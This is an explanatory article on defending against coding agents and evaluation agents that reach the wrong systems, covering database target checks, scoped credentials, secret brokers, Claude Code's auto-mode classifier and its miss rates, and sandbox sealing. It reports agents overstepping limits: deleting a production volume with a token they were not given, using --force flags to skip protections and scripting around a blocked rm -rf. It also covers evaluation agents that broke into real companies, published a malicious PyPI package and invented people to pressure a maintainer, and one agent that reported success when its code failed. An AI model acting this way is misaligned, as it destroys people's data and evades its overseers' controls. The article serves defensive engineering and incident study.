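With the production value in the terminal, the script would have stopped with the message `db.shop.example:5432 is not a test database`. The message contains the host but not the password, so it is safe to show to the agent. The check works only if its lines come after the script has loaded its settings and the script uses the same variable to connect.

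The address comparison comes before any contact because logging in to an unknown server, such as one behind a made-up name, can reveal the password to whoever runs it.

### Asking a service what it is

An allowed address can still lead to the wrong system. Developers often reach a remote database through a tunnel, which forwards a port on their own machine to the remote server. While the tunnel is open, `localhost:5432` may be the production database, and the Python check above would pass. The service's own answer is harder to get wrong:

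| Service | Request | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | The account number |
| PostgreSQL | `SELECT system_identifier FROM pg_control_system();` | A number that PostgreSQL generates when somebody sets up the server |
| Kubernetes (software that runs programs on a cluster) | `kubectl get namespace kube-system -o yaml` | The `uid` value, which differs between clusters |
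| Terraform | `terraform state pull` | The lineage and the list of resources |

These identities don't always distinguish one system from another. Two systems in the same account share an account number, as the DataTalks.Club case shows. Copying a server's disk also copies its PostgreSQL number, so a staging database made from a copy of production's disk has the same number as production.

A team can close the second gap with a marker, such as a small table named `this_is_a_test_database` that exists only in test copies. The reset script checks for the table and stops if it's missing. If somebody overwrites the test database with production data, the marker disappears and the script won't run. A script that deletes every table, like the shop's, has to create the marker again at the end. Anyone who copies a test database into production has to remove the marker first, or the script will be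 able to run there.

### Keeping the check in force

Agents may try to get around a refusal. Prisma reports that its error messages named the options that skip the protection, `--force` and `--accept-data-loss`, and that agents used them. A refusal message should therefore name the system that failed the check and tell the agent to ask the owner. Permitting a new system should require changing the list from an account that the agent can't use.

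One check at the start isn't enough, because a target can change during a session. Grigorev's state file changed between the plan and the deletion. Xu and colleagues faced a similar problem with files that disappear after startup, and their tool, PCheck, can repeat its checks at intervals. For a coding agent, it is more useful to check immediately before a command that deletes or overwrites data. Putting the comparison inside the reset script ensures that it runs then, however the agent starts the script.

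The owner should also test the check. Setting `DATABASE_URL` to an address ending in `.invalid`, which is reserved so that it never leads to a real site, should stop the agent from starting. Each type of setting needs its own test, since a check that reads `DATABASE_URL` correctly may miss `AWS_PROFILE`.

Even a check that passes all these trials protects only the settings and scripts it was written to cover. Grigorev recounts a post about a user who had blocked the deletion command `rm -rf`, only for Codex to write a Python script that did the same thing. An agent can likewise bypass the shop's protected reset script by writing its own, so the owner still needs a blocked route to the real system or a credential that can't delete anything.

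## Limiting the credentials an agent can use

Target checks don't help when an agent uses a credential that nobody meant it to have, as happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The damage then depends on what the credential permits.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment. A credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting provider Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services, but it also worked for every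 other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. A single `volumeDelete` request removed the production data in nine seconds, and Railway did not require confirmation.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

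When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If that is true, the agent was mistaken about the target. Either way, it used a token it had not been given to do something nobody had requested. A model can write a plausible explanation from the session record after the fact, so the agent's answer is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

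Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every one was "effectively root". Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token in this case covered the whole account, but that narrower tokens existed for one workspace or for one project and environment. He conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes limit where the holder can act but not which operations the holder can perform. Only the logins for third-party apps limit both. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment, but largely right that they could not be limited by operation.

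Railway recovered the data, although more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

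Other customers could not count on the same result. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the PocketOS case the company extended the same grace period to the API.

### Separate accounts and narrower tokens

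If production has its own account, a credential for the test account can't change production, whichever database the agent selects. PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but one token covered both. A second account would have helped only if the agent's machine held no production token. The domain token may well have needed access to production, since customers use those domains to reach the live service. In that case, PocketOS would also have had to keep that token off the agent's machine.

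A token limited by action or resource can be safer even if the agent finds it. This is how the deletion request would have fared with different tokens:

| Token in the file | Result of the request |
|---|---|
| Whole account, all operations (the real one) | Railway deletes the volume |
| Production environment, all operations | Railway deletes the volume |
| Staging environment, all operations | Railway refuses, unless the environments share the volume |
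| All environments, custom domains only | Railway refuses |

Limiting the token to domains would have been the most reliable choice, because it would have worked regardless of which environment the volume belonged to. But many services don't offer such limits. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, notes that every password for the hosted database Prisma Postgres gives full read and write access, and that the owner can't restrict a password to certain tables.

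An ordinary PostgreSQL database does allow restrictions. Two commands would give an agent read-only access to the invented shop's data:

```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent;
```

With this account in `DATABASE_URL`, the shop's reset script stops at the first table it tries to delete, because PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner or an administrator delete it. The agent can still read every customer's address, so the account should have access to only the tables the agent needs.

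The agent should also have its own account rather than use the developer's, so that if something goes wrong, the owner can disable the agent's account without locking out the developer. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommended this after the PocketOS case, along with minimal permissions and a log of the agent's actions. His company sells security products, but the advice costs little to follow.

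### Short lifetimes and setup secrets

If the PocketOS token had expired an hour after the domain change it was created for, Railway would have refused the agent's request. Short lifetimes mainly protect against the misuse of forgotten credentials. They do much less to stop an agent from misusing a token it needs for its current task, since a deletion takes only seconds.

Temporary credentials reduce the value of stolen secrets because they expire even if their owner forgets about them. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway and decrypted customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Customers then had to replace any permanent password among those variables. Datta warns that creating a new Prisma Postgres password does not disable the old one, so a customer who stops there remains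 exposed.

Some secrets are needed only to set up the agent's environment, for example to download private packages. A setup script can use the secret and remove it before the agent starts. At PocketOS, clearing the environment variables would not have been enough because the token was in a file. Keeping the token from the agent would have required running it in a fresh container with only the files for its task. Setup tools can also save the secret in a configuration file or a log, so the script should search the finished container for the secret's exact value.

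Throughout the session, the harness needs the key it uses to contact the model. In Dhuri's test, three of the four agents had their own key among those left in the environment by mistake. The harness can keep its key in its own process and start the agent's commands with a separate set of environment variables that doesn't include it.

### Making calls through a broker

A broker is a program that holds the secret and makes the authenticated call for the agent. A typical call works like this:

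1. The owner stores the secret in the broker with the address of the service and the operations that the agent may perform.
2. The harness gives the agent a name for the connection, such as `shop-orders`, but no key.
3. The agent sends the broker this name and the request it wants to make.
4. The broker compares the request with the owner's settings and refuses it if they don't allow it.
5. The broker adds the secret, sends the request to the stored address and records the call.
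6. The broker returns the service's reply to the agent without the secret.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker made by their employer, Corvic. They ran code where an agent's code would run, gave it access to one connection at a time, and made 16 checks whose expected results they had specified in advance. The code could call GitHub as a signed-in user, although it had no GitHub credential. They found no secret in its 20 environment variables or at any of 12 file locations where secrets are usually stored. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential.

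All 16 checks gave the expected result, but one connection didn't work. The broker put the key for an economic data service in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address. The call failed without exposing the key. The 16 checks cover only a few selected ways to leak a secret, so they don't give a failure rate for brokers. For example, Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, where a service sends the caller to another address and a badly designed broker might send the secret there too.

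Hiding the key doesn't stop an agent from asking the broker for a harmful action. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which requests usually all go to one address and name the operation in their text. A broker that checked only the address would have forwarded `volumeDelete` just as it would a domain change. To block the deletion, it would have had to read the request and allow only domain operations. On a scale that runs to 25, Kenney and colleagues judge that a broker lowers the risk of pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the risk of a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

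In some designs, the broker does more of the checking. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that accepts only requests in a predefined form and runs remote commands itself, so the agent never receives a login. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) issues a new short-lived token for each subtask, ties it to one agent and checks every call. An agent can still perform a permitted operation on the wrong target. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access, confirms that a token is valid and has the right permissions but doesn't prevent an attacker from steering the agent to the wrong target.

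### Keys in secure hardware

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan proposes replacing copyable tokens with keys that never leave a security chip. The design resembles passkeys, which let people sign in with a key stored on their device. Each service gets its own key, and a separate program called the authenticator uses the keys to sign the agent's requests. The harness reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't get a signature for a site other than the one it is connected to.

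A person first signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval. For each of those actions, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action. The service checks the signatures and the mandate before it issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key.

At PocketOS, this would have left no usable token in a file, and Crane could have received a message on his phone asking him to approve the deletion. But the design has not been fully implemented, and services would have to support it. For services that don't, Ganesan falls back on a broker with ordinary tokens. He also acknowledges that an attacker who steers the agent can still misuse any service the mandate permits.

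### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful with a live database. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, given how dangerous the commands were.

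Many users also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 43% of command-line users have added rules that permit any command starting with a given word, such as `python`, which in practice allows almost anything.

### How auto mode works and how often it fails

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it labels unsafe. Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. It has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

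The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project. For most other actions, a fast first stage either allows the action or flags it for a slower second stage to examine. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might skew its decision, or the results of commands, which might contain planted instructions. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user, or ends the session if it is running unattended.

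Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test material | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions (March) | Missed | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out (March) | Missed | 5.7% |
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees (March) | Blocked although harmless | 0.4% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study (August) | Missed | 11% |

The 17% rate is the most relevant to a case like PocketOS because it comes from agents that exceeded their task in real sessions. The sample was only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

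An outside test gave a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on operations tasks with deliberately vague instructions. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked about 20% of the harmless ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones that did. The agents had to guess what the user meant much more often than in ordinary work, so 81% is too high as an everyday estimate. It is still a reason to avoid combining auto mode with vague requests such as "delete the old one". The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

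For users who approve nearly everything, auto mode is probably an improvement. In the tester study, it blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed only 6 that a person had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production.

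The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, so this classifier was not involved. Its rules on irreversible deletion and searching for spare tokens would have been good grounds for blocking the request. But it could not have checked which environment the volume belonged to, because it doesn't receive command results.

### Judging a command by its effects

A command's wording may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a container with the network off. Caper records which files the command reads or changes and which addresses it tries to contact. A model then compares these effects with the user's task. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

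Caper had a lower rate of harm than six existing systems, including auto mode. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8–21.2% with the others. The gap was larger on 102 tasks that Wu and colleagues adapted, in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites files. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of these, and the others in at least 35.3%. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

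This method suits local commands better than calls to a hosting provider. Caper can restore a deleted folder in its container, but it could not have undone the deletion of a volume at Railway. It could only have blocked the connection and reported the attempt.

### Written rules and ignore files

PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor supplies its own. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, so taken literally it doesn't cover a request to a hosting provider. More importantly, an agent that ignores or misreads a rule can still do what the rule forbids.

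Dhuri compared a one-page rules file with a gate that blocks forbidden requests to a practice service. With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked them all. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of another 45 runs, which had no gate and a neutral file of the same length.

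The rules file also unexpectedly lowered the share of hidden tests that Codex's code passed, from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the safeguard, which the tests weren't written to handle. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported success although its code failed most of the hidden tests.

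Shell commands can bypass ignore files, even if every command that mentions `.env` is blocked. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, `python3 scripts/check-deps.py` appears to check a project's dependencies, but the script also opens `.env` and tries to contact outside addresses. It is safer to leave `.env` out of the agent's container, or to run the agent as a system user without permission to read it.

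### What tighter limits cost

Every limit blocks some legitimate work. Auto mode raises false alarms on 0.4% of tool calls, so a session with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one if they occurred independently. An agent can usually recover from a false alarm by trying another approach. A missing permission is harder to work around and may end an unattended task. A token that expires after an hour can interrupt a three-hour job unless a broker renews it.

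A developer who gets 100 approval prompts a day and spends 20 seconds carefully reviewing each would spend about 33 minutes a day on them. Anthropic reports that, at customer companies that adopted auto mode, developers who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests, but more productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it. Sandboxes and separate accounts take time to set up and maintain, and somebody has to change the settings whenever the agent needs a new service.

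It makes sense to limit access to production most strictly and give the agent more freedom elsewhere. An agent that has only test credentials and no route to production can work without asking for permission, which leaves a person time to read the few requests that affect live systems. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the rejected plans may be unsuitable rather than dangerous.

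For an irreversible action, the confirmation has to reach the person through a channel that the agent can't use, such as a phone. If Railway had asked for the volume's name in a second API request, the agent could have supplied it. A delay before permanent deletion, like the 48 hours Railway now allows, barely inconveniences developers and helps even if everyone approved the wrong request.

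## How evaluation environments reached real organisations in 2026

Limiting an agent's credentials protects the systems of whoever issues them. It does much less to protect everyone else, because an agent with internet access may find someone else's system with a weak password or none. In 2026, agents under evaluation broke into several organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

Most of the known break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that checks AI models for security risks before their release. The agents in these tests should have had no internet access, but they did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access but didn't tell them how they could use it. In October, agents in a test by the firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI.

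### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had deliberately broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models.

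All seven runs were capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Anthropic told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. It did not tell them which systems were in scope or limit where they could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in capability tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

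Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and the same scenario. The agent had to attack an invented company whose name happened to match a real company's domain name. It had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet and attacked that instead. Across the four runs, the agent obtained credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure, and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, details missing from the July report.

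In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 found a second invented company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The agent wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware. The agent obtained this company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases. It did not know the company existed when it published the package.

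In the third incident, an internal research model also could not reach its simulated target. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's online application, partly by using credentials the application had exposed. The model stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise.

Less is known about the January case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment and does not consider this incident worse than the other three.

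### Route, permission and selection

As in the shop's reset, the agents needed a route, permission and selection. The unintended internet connection was the route. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it until July. Anthropic also concedes that checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

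Permission mostly came from the victims' own weak security, such as easily guessed passwords and services that required no login. Publishing the package did not require a weakness, because anyone can open a PyPI account. An evaluator can withhold its own credentials from an agent, but it can't fix other organisations' security, so the route is the only condition it can reliably remove for their systems.

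Real organisations were selected through a company name in one case, a package name in a document in another, and a scan in the third. Giving the invented company a different name would have spared the real company whose name it shared, but would not have prevented the package or the break-in that followed the scan.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also been involved in an incident. The incident described in OpenAI's August statement (2026) is very similar to the Opus 4.7 case. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but the connection was open by mistake, and the invented target's name matched a real domain. One model got into the real website through what appeared to be a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no impact beyond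 the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. In the statement Willison quotes, Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests at Irregular in May. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison summarises, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google learned of the intrusions in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the newspaper contacted it. Google had not considered them worth disclosing because the model had not harmed the companies.

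The Google cases might still be unknown if the newspaper had not asked questions, so the number of published incidents is a minimum. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether the problem had affected any other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* deals mainly with an invented company name that matched a real domain. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get data from a company's production database. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the check missed this little-known domain. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain, although the instructions gave them the internal addresses of the simulated target along with the company's name.

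This fits Anthropic's statement that the prompts set no limits. An internal address gives an agent a starting point, but does not rule out trying other systems if that address fails to respond.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree on how many things went wrong. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and treats the later disclosures as part of it. But Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents took place in a different scenario, and neither the PyPI package nor the scan of 9,000 targets involved the matching domain. The common cause was the open internet connection, to which Irregular itself attributes most of the problems. Withdrawing only the scenario with the matching domain would have left the others exposed. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

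In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward argues that several incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. He also notes that Irregular gives three explanations for the name match: human oversight, a domain too obscure for the check to find, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test is designed. Irregular plans to recheck names continuously, but this directly addresses only the third explanation. If the domain already existed and the first check missed it, the same check might miss it again.

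Irregular has said that it has no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. Its customers are the AI companies, so this statement does not cover the organisations that the agents broke into, which had never hired Irregular.

Irregular wrote in its post that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but the post appeared in August, about a month before Google commented. Either Irregular did not count the Google cases as part of the issue, or it published before every affected customer had commented.

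### Intended access with no rules for its use

AISI ran its test 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave the agents live internet access so that their conditions would be similar to a human attacker's, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI says that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could and could not use the open internet. AISI had meant the agents to download tools and to attack only the simulated networks.

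AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, but the set-up didn't work.

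AISI found no resulting harm, but some actions had limited real effects. For example, a member of the public became suspicious and opened the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

The agents' internet connection was part of the design, so a connection test before the evaluation began would have found nothing wrong. It was meant for downloading tools, but it also let the agents open accounts, send messages and publish code. They didn't need stolen credentials to do this, because sites such as GitHub let almost anyone sign up.

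AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Tor is a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

### Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents from an alignment evaluation probed its site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access any private data. Trajectory Labs, which ran the evaluation, published its own report on the same day, 13 November.

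*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both reports. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. They searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers that were not there. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it. This happened twice. There was also a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

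Redirecting the agents changed which machine the website's name pointed to, but they could still reach the real site. The environment did not present Epoch as an invented company, so this was not another case of a real organisation standing in for a simulated one.

Several of these tests had no solution the agent could reach. Trajectory's task was impossible by design, and Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model could not get to their practice targets. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's scope. The lack of a reachable solution probably explains part of the agents' behaviour, since an agent that can reach its target has less reason to look elsewhere. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so making a task solvable is not enough to keep an agent within the task's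 scope.

### OpenAI's other cases

Among OpenAI's published cases, the one at Irregular is the clearest example of an agent attacking a real system it had mistaken for part of an exercise. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used outside services such as GitHub, which were separate from the simulated networks in the prompt.

The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal appears to have a different cause. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) examined the public traces after reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked the Australian government. Their paper, *Rogue Agents Investigation*, concludes that the agents' original task was to research public health and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation. When the agents had trouble retrieving the data, they used outside services to get around their sandbox's limits. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable,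 Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the activity against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to 20–21 June.

These agents needed figures that only the real institute could provide, so there was no simulated institute to confuse it with. They failed by going beyond looking things up. The same probably applies to most of the 55 websites in Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026). Most of the data that agents collected from them was public, but Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data because they couldn't see OpenAI's records and some of the public traces had disappeared.

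According to Willison, agents that left thousands of messages for one another on public wikis were also doing web research and were meant to have some access to the live web. Cable and colleagues date an attack on RubyGems, a public registry of code packages, to the same months. The dates alone don't show whether the agents thought RubyGems was part of an exercise.

### The incident rate

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which the agent could have obtained internet access. Six of them led to unauthorised access to a real organisation:

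6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.000043, or about 4 in 100,000

If the runs were independent, the rate would have a 95% range, from chance alone, of roughly 2 to 9 in 100,000. But four of the six runs shared a scenario, a model and a victim. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents, a rate of about 2 in 100,000 with a 95% range of 0.4 to 6.

An average over all scenarios also hides large differences between them. If Anthropic had run the scenario with the matching name 1,000 times (an invented number), four break-ins would be a rate of 400 in 100,000 for that scenario, compared with about 1.4 in 100,000 for all the others. A single design mistake can therefore account for most of the average rate.

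The total of 141,006 is uncertain too. An agent in a properly sealed environment can't attack a real company, so including sealed runs lowers the rate. If only a tenth of the runs had a live connection, the rate among those would be about 43 in 100,000.

The first search overlooked the set of runs that included the fourth incident, so its count was incomplete. Adding the incident does not make the rate seven in 141,006, because the total must also grow by the number of runs in that set. A far wider search later found no other case of similar or worse severity, but it does not rule out milder ones.

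Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's figure is consistent with this but does not confirm it, because the two companies counted different sets of runs. Irregular did not publish the number of incidents or simulations. The known incidents now include seven runs from Anthropic, at least one each from OpenAI and Meta, and three cases from Google. If each of Google's cases was a separate run, the total is at least 12, and Irregular's claim requires more than 120,000 advanced simulations. This is possible for a company that runs thousands before a single model's release.

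AISI's rate was much higher. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate:

| Model in AISI's test | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI's rate of a few per cent is higher than Anthropic's 4 in 100,000 partly because AISI counted actions such as registering an account with an outside service, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. Every AISI run also had a working internet connection, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Even so, an evaluator that gives a capable model a hard hacking task and an open internet connection can expect a risk closer to AISI's rate than to Anthropic's.

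### Who noticed, and when

By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic and Irregular learned of the incident only from the July review. The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, 12 to 16 weeks before Anthropic found it.

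The table leaves out Meta and Google, which have published few details of their tests. Every case met all three conditions, and the fourth column lists the ones that the evaluators themselves had left open.

| Case | Cause | Instructions to the agent | Left open | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 at Irregular | Unintended internet access | Simulation without internet; no stated scope | Route | Anthropic, after at least six months |
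| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Unintended internet access; invented name matched a real domain | Simulation without internet; no stated scope | Route and selection | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Unintended internet access; a document named a package that anyone could publish | Simulation without internet; no stated scope | Route and selection | PyPI removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic found the incident on 24 July |
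| Research model at Irregular | Unintended internet access; practice target out of reach | Simulation without internet; no stated scope | Route | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Unintended internet access; invented name matched a real domain | Simulated target, no internet | Route and selection | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Intended internet access without rules for its use | Networks in and out of scope; nothing on how to use the internet | Route, on purpose | AISI's security team, within three days |
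| Agents at Trajectory Labs | Impossible task with access to Epoch's live site | Never stop or give up | Route, even after the redirect | Trajectory Labs, apparently within October |

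## Sealing an evaluation environment and proving that it is sealed

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, before that year's incidents, its cyber evaluations relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, the agents could reach the internet and nobody noticed. A sealed environment needs several barriers and a check that fails if any of them is missing.

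### Anthropic's requirements for partners

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic set out requirements for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They apply in full to cyber evaluations in which the partner uses its own harness, sandbox or agent. Anthropic resumed outside testing on these terms and says it follows them internally too. Partners have to:

- run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and check the configuration before every evaluation
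- allow only one outside connection, to the model's API, and keep the API keys outside the sandbox
- let the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape
- confirm that the task has a solution
- state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope
- monitor each run live and end it if the agent leaves the scope

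A test in which a model tries to escape its sandbox needs to run under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is instructed to stop and report if it gets out.

Anthropic wants partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". At Irregular, the claim was false. An agent that believes such a claim may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation, whereas an instruction still applies even if somebody has left the connection open. Anthropic thinks the false claim may have contributed to its models' behaviour, but gives no measurement of how much the wording matters.

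### The steps in order

Anthropic's list says little about the secrets, packages and names inside a test, which also influenced what happened in 2026. The following procedure includes them:

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. Block all egress except to the model | A program in the sandbox gets an answer from outside |
| 2. Keep API keys outside the sandbox | A search of its files and variables finds a real key |
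| 3. Use invented secrets | A real service accepts one |
| 4. Copy the necessary packages in | An installation fails, or a package arrives that nobody copied |
| 5. Use reserved names and addresses | A name in the test has an owner outside it |
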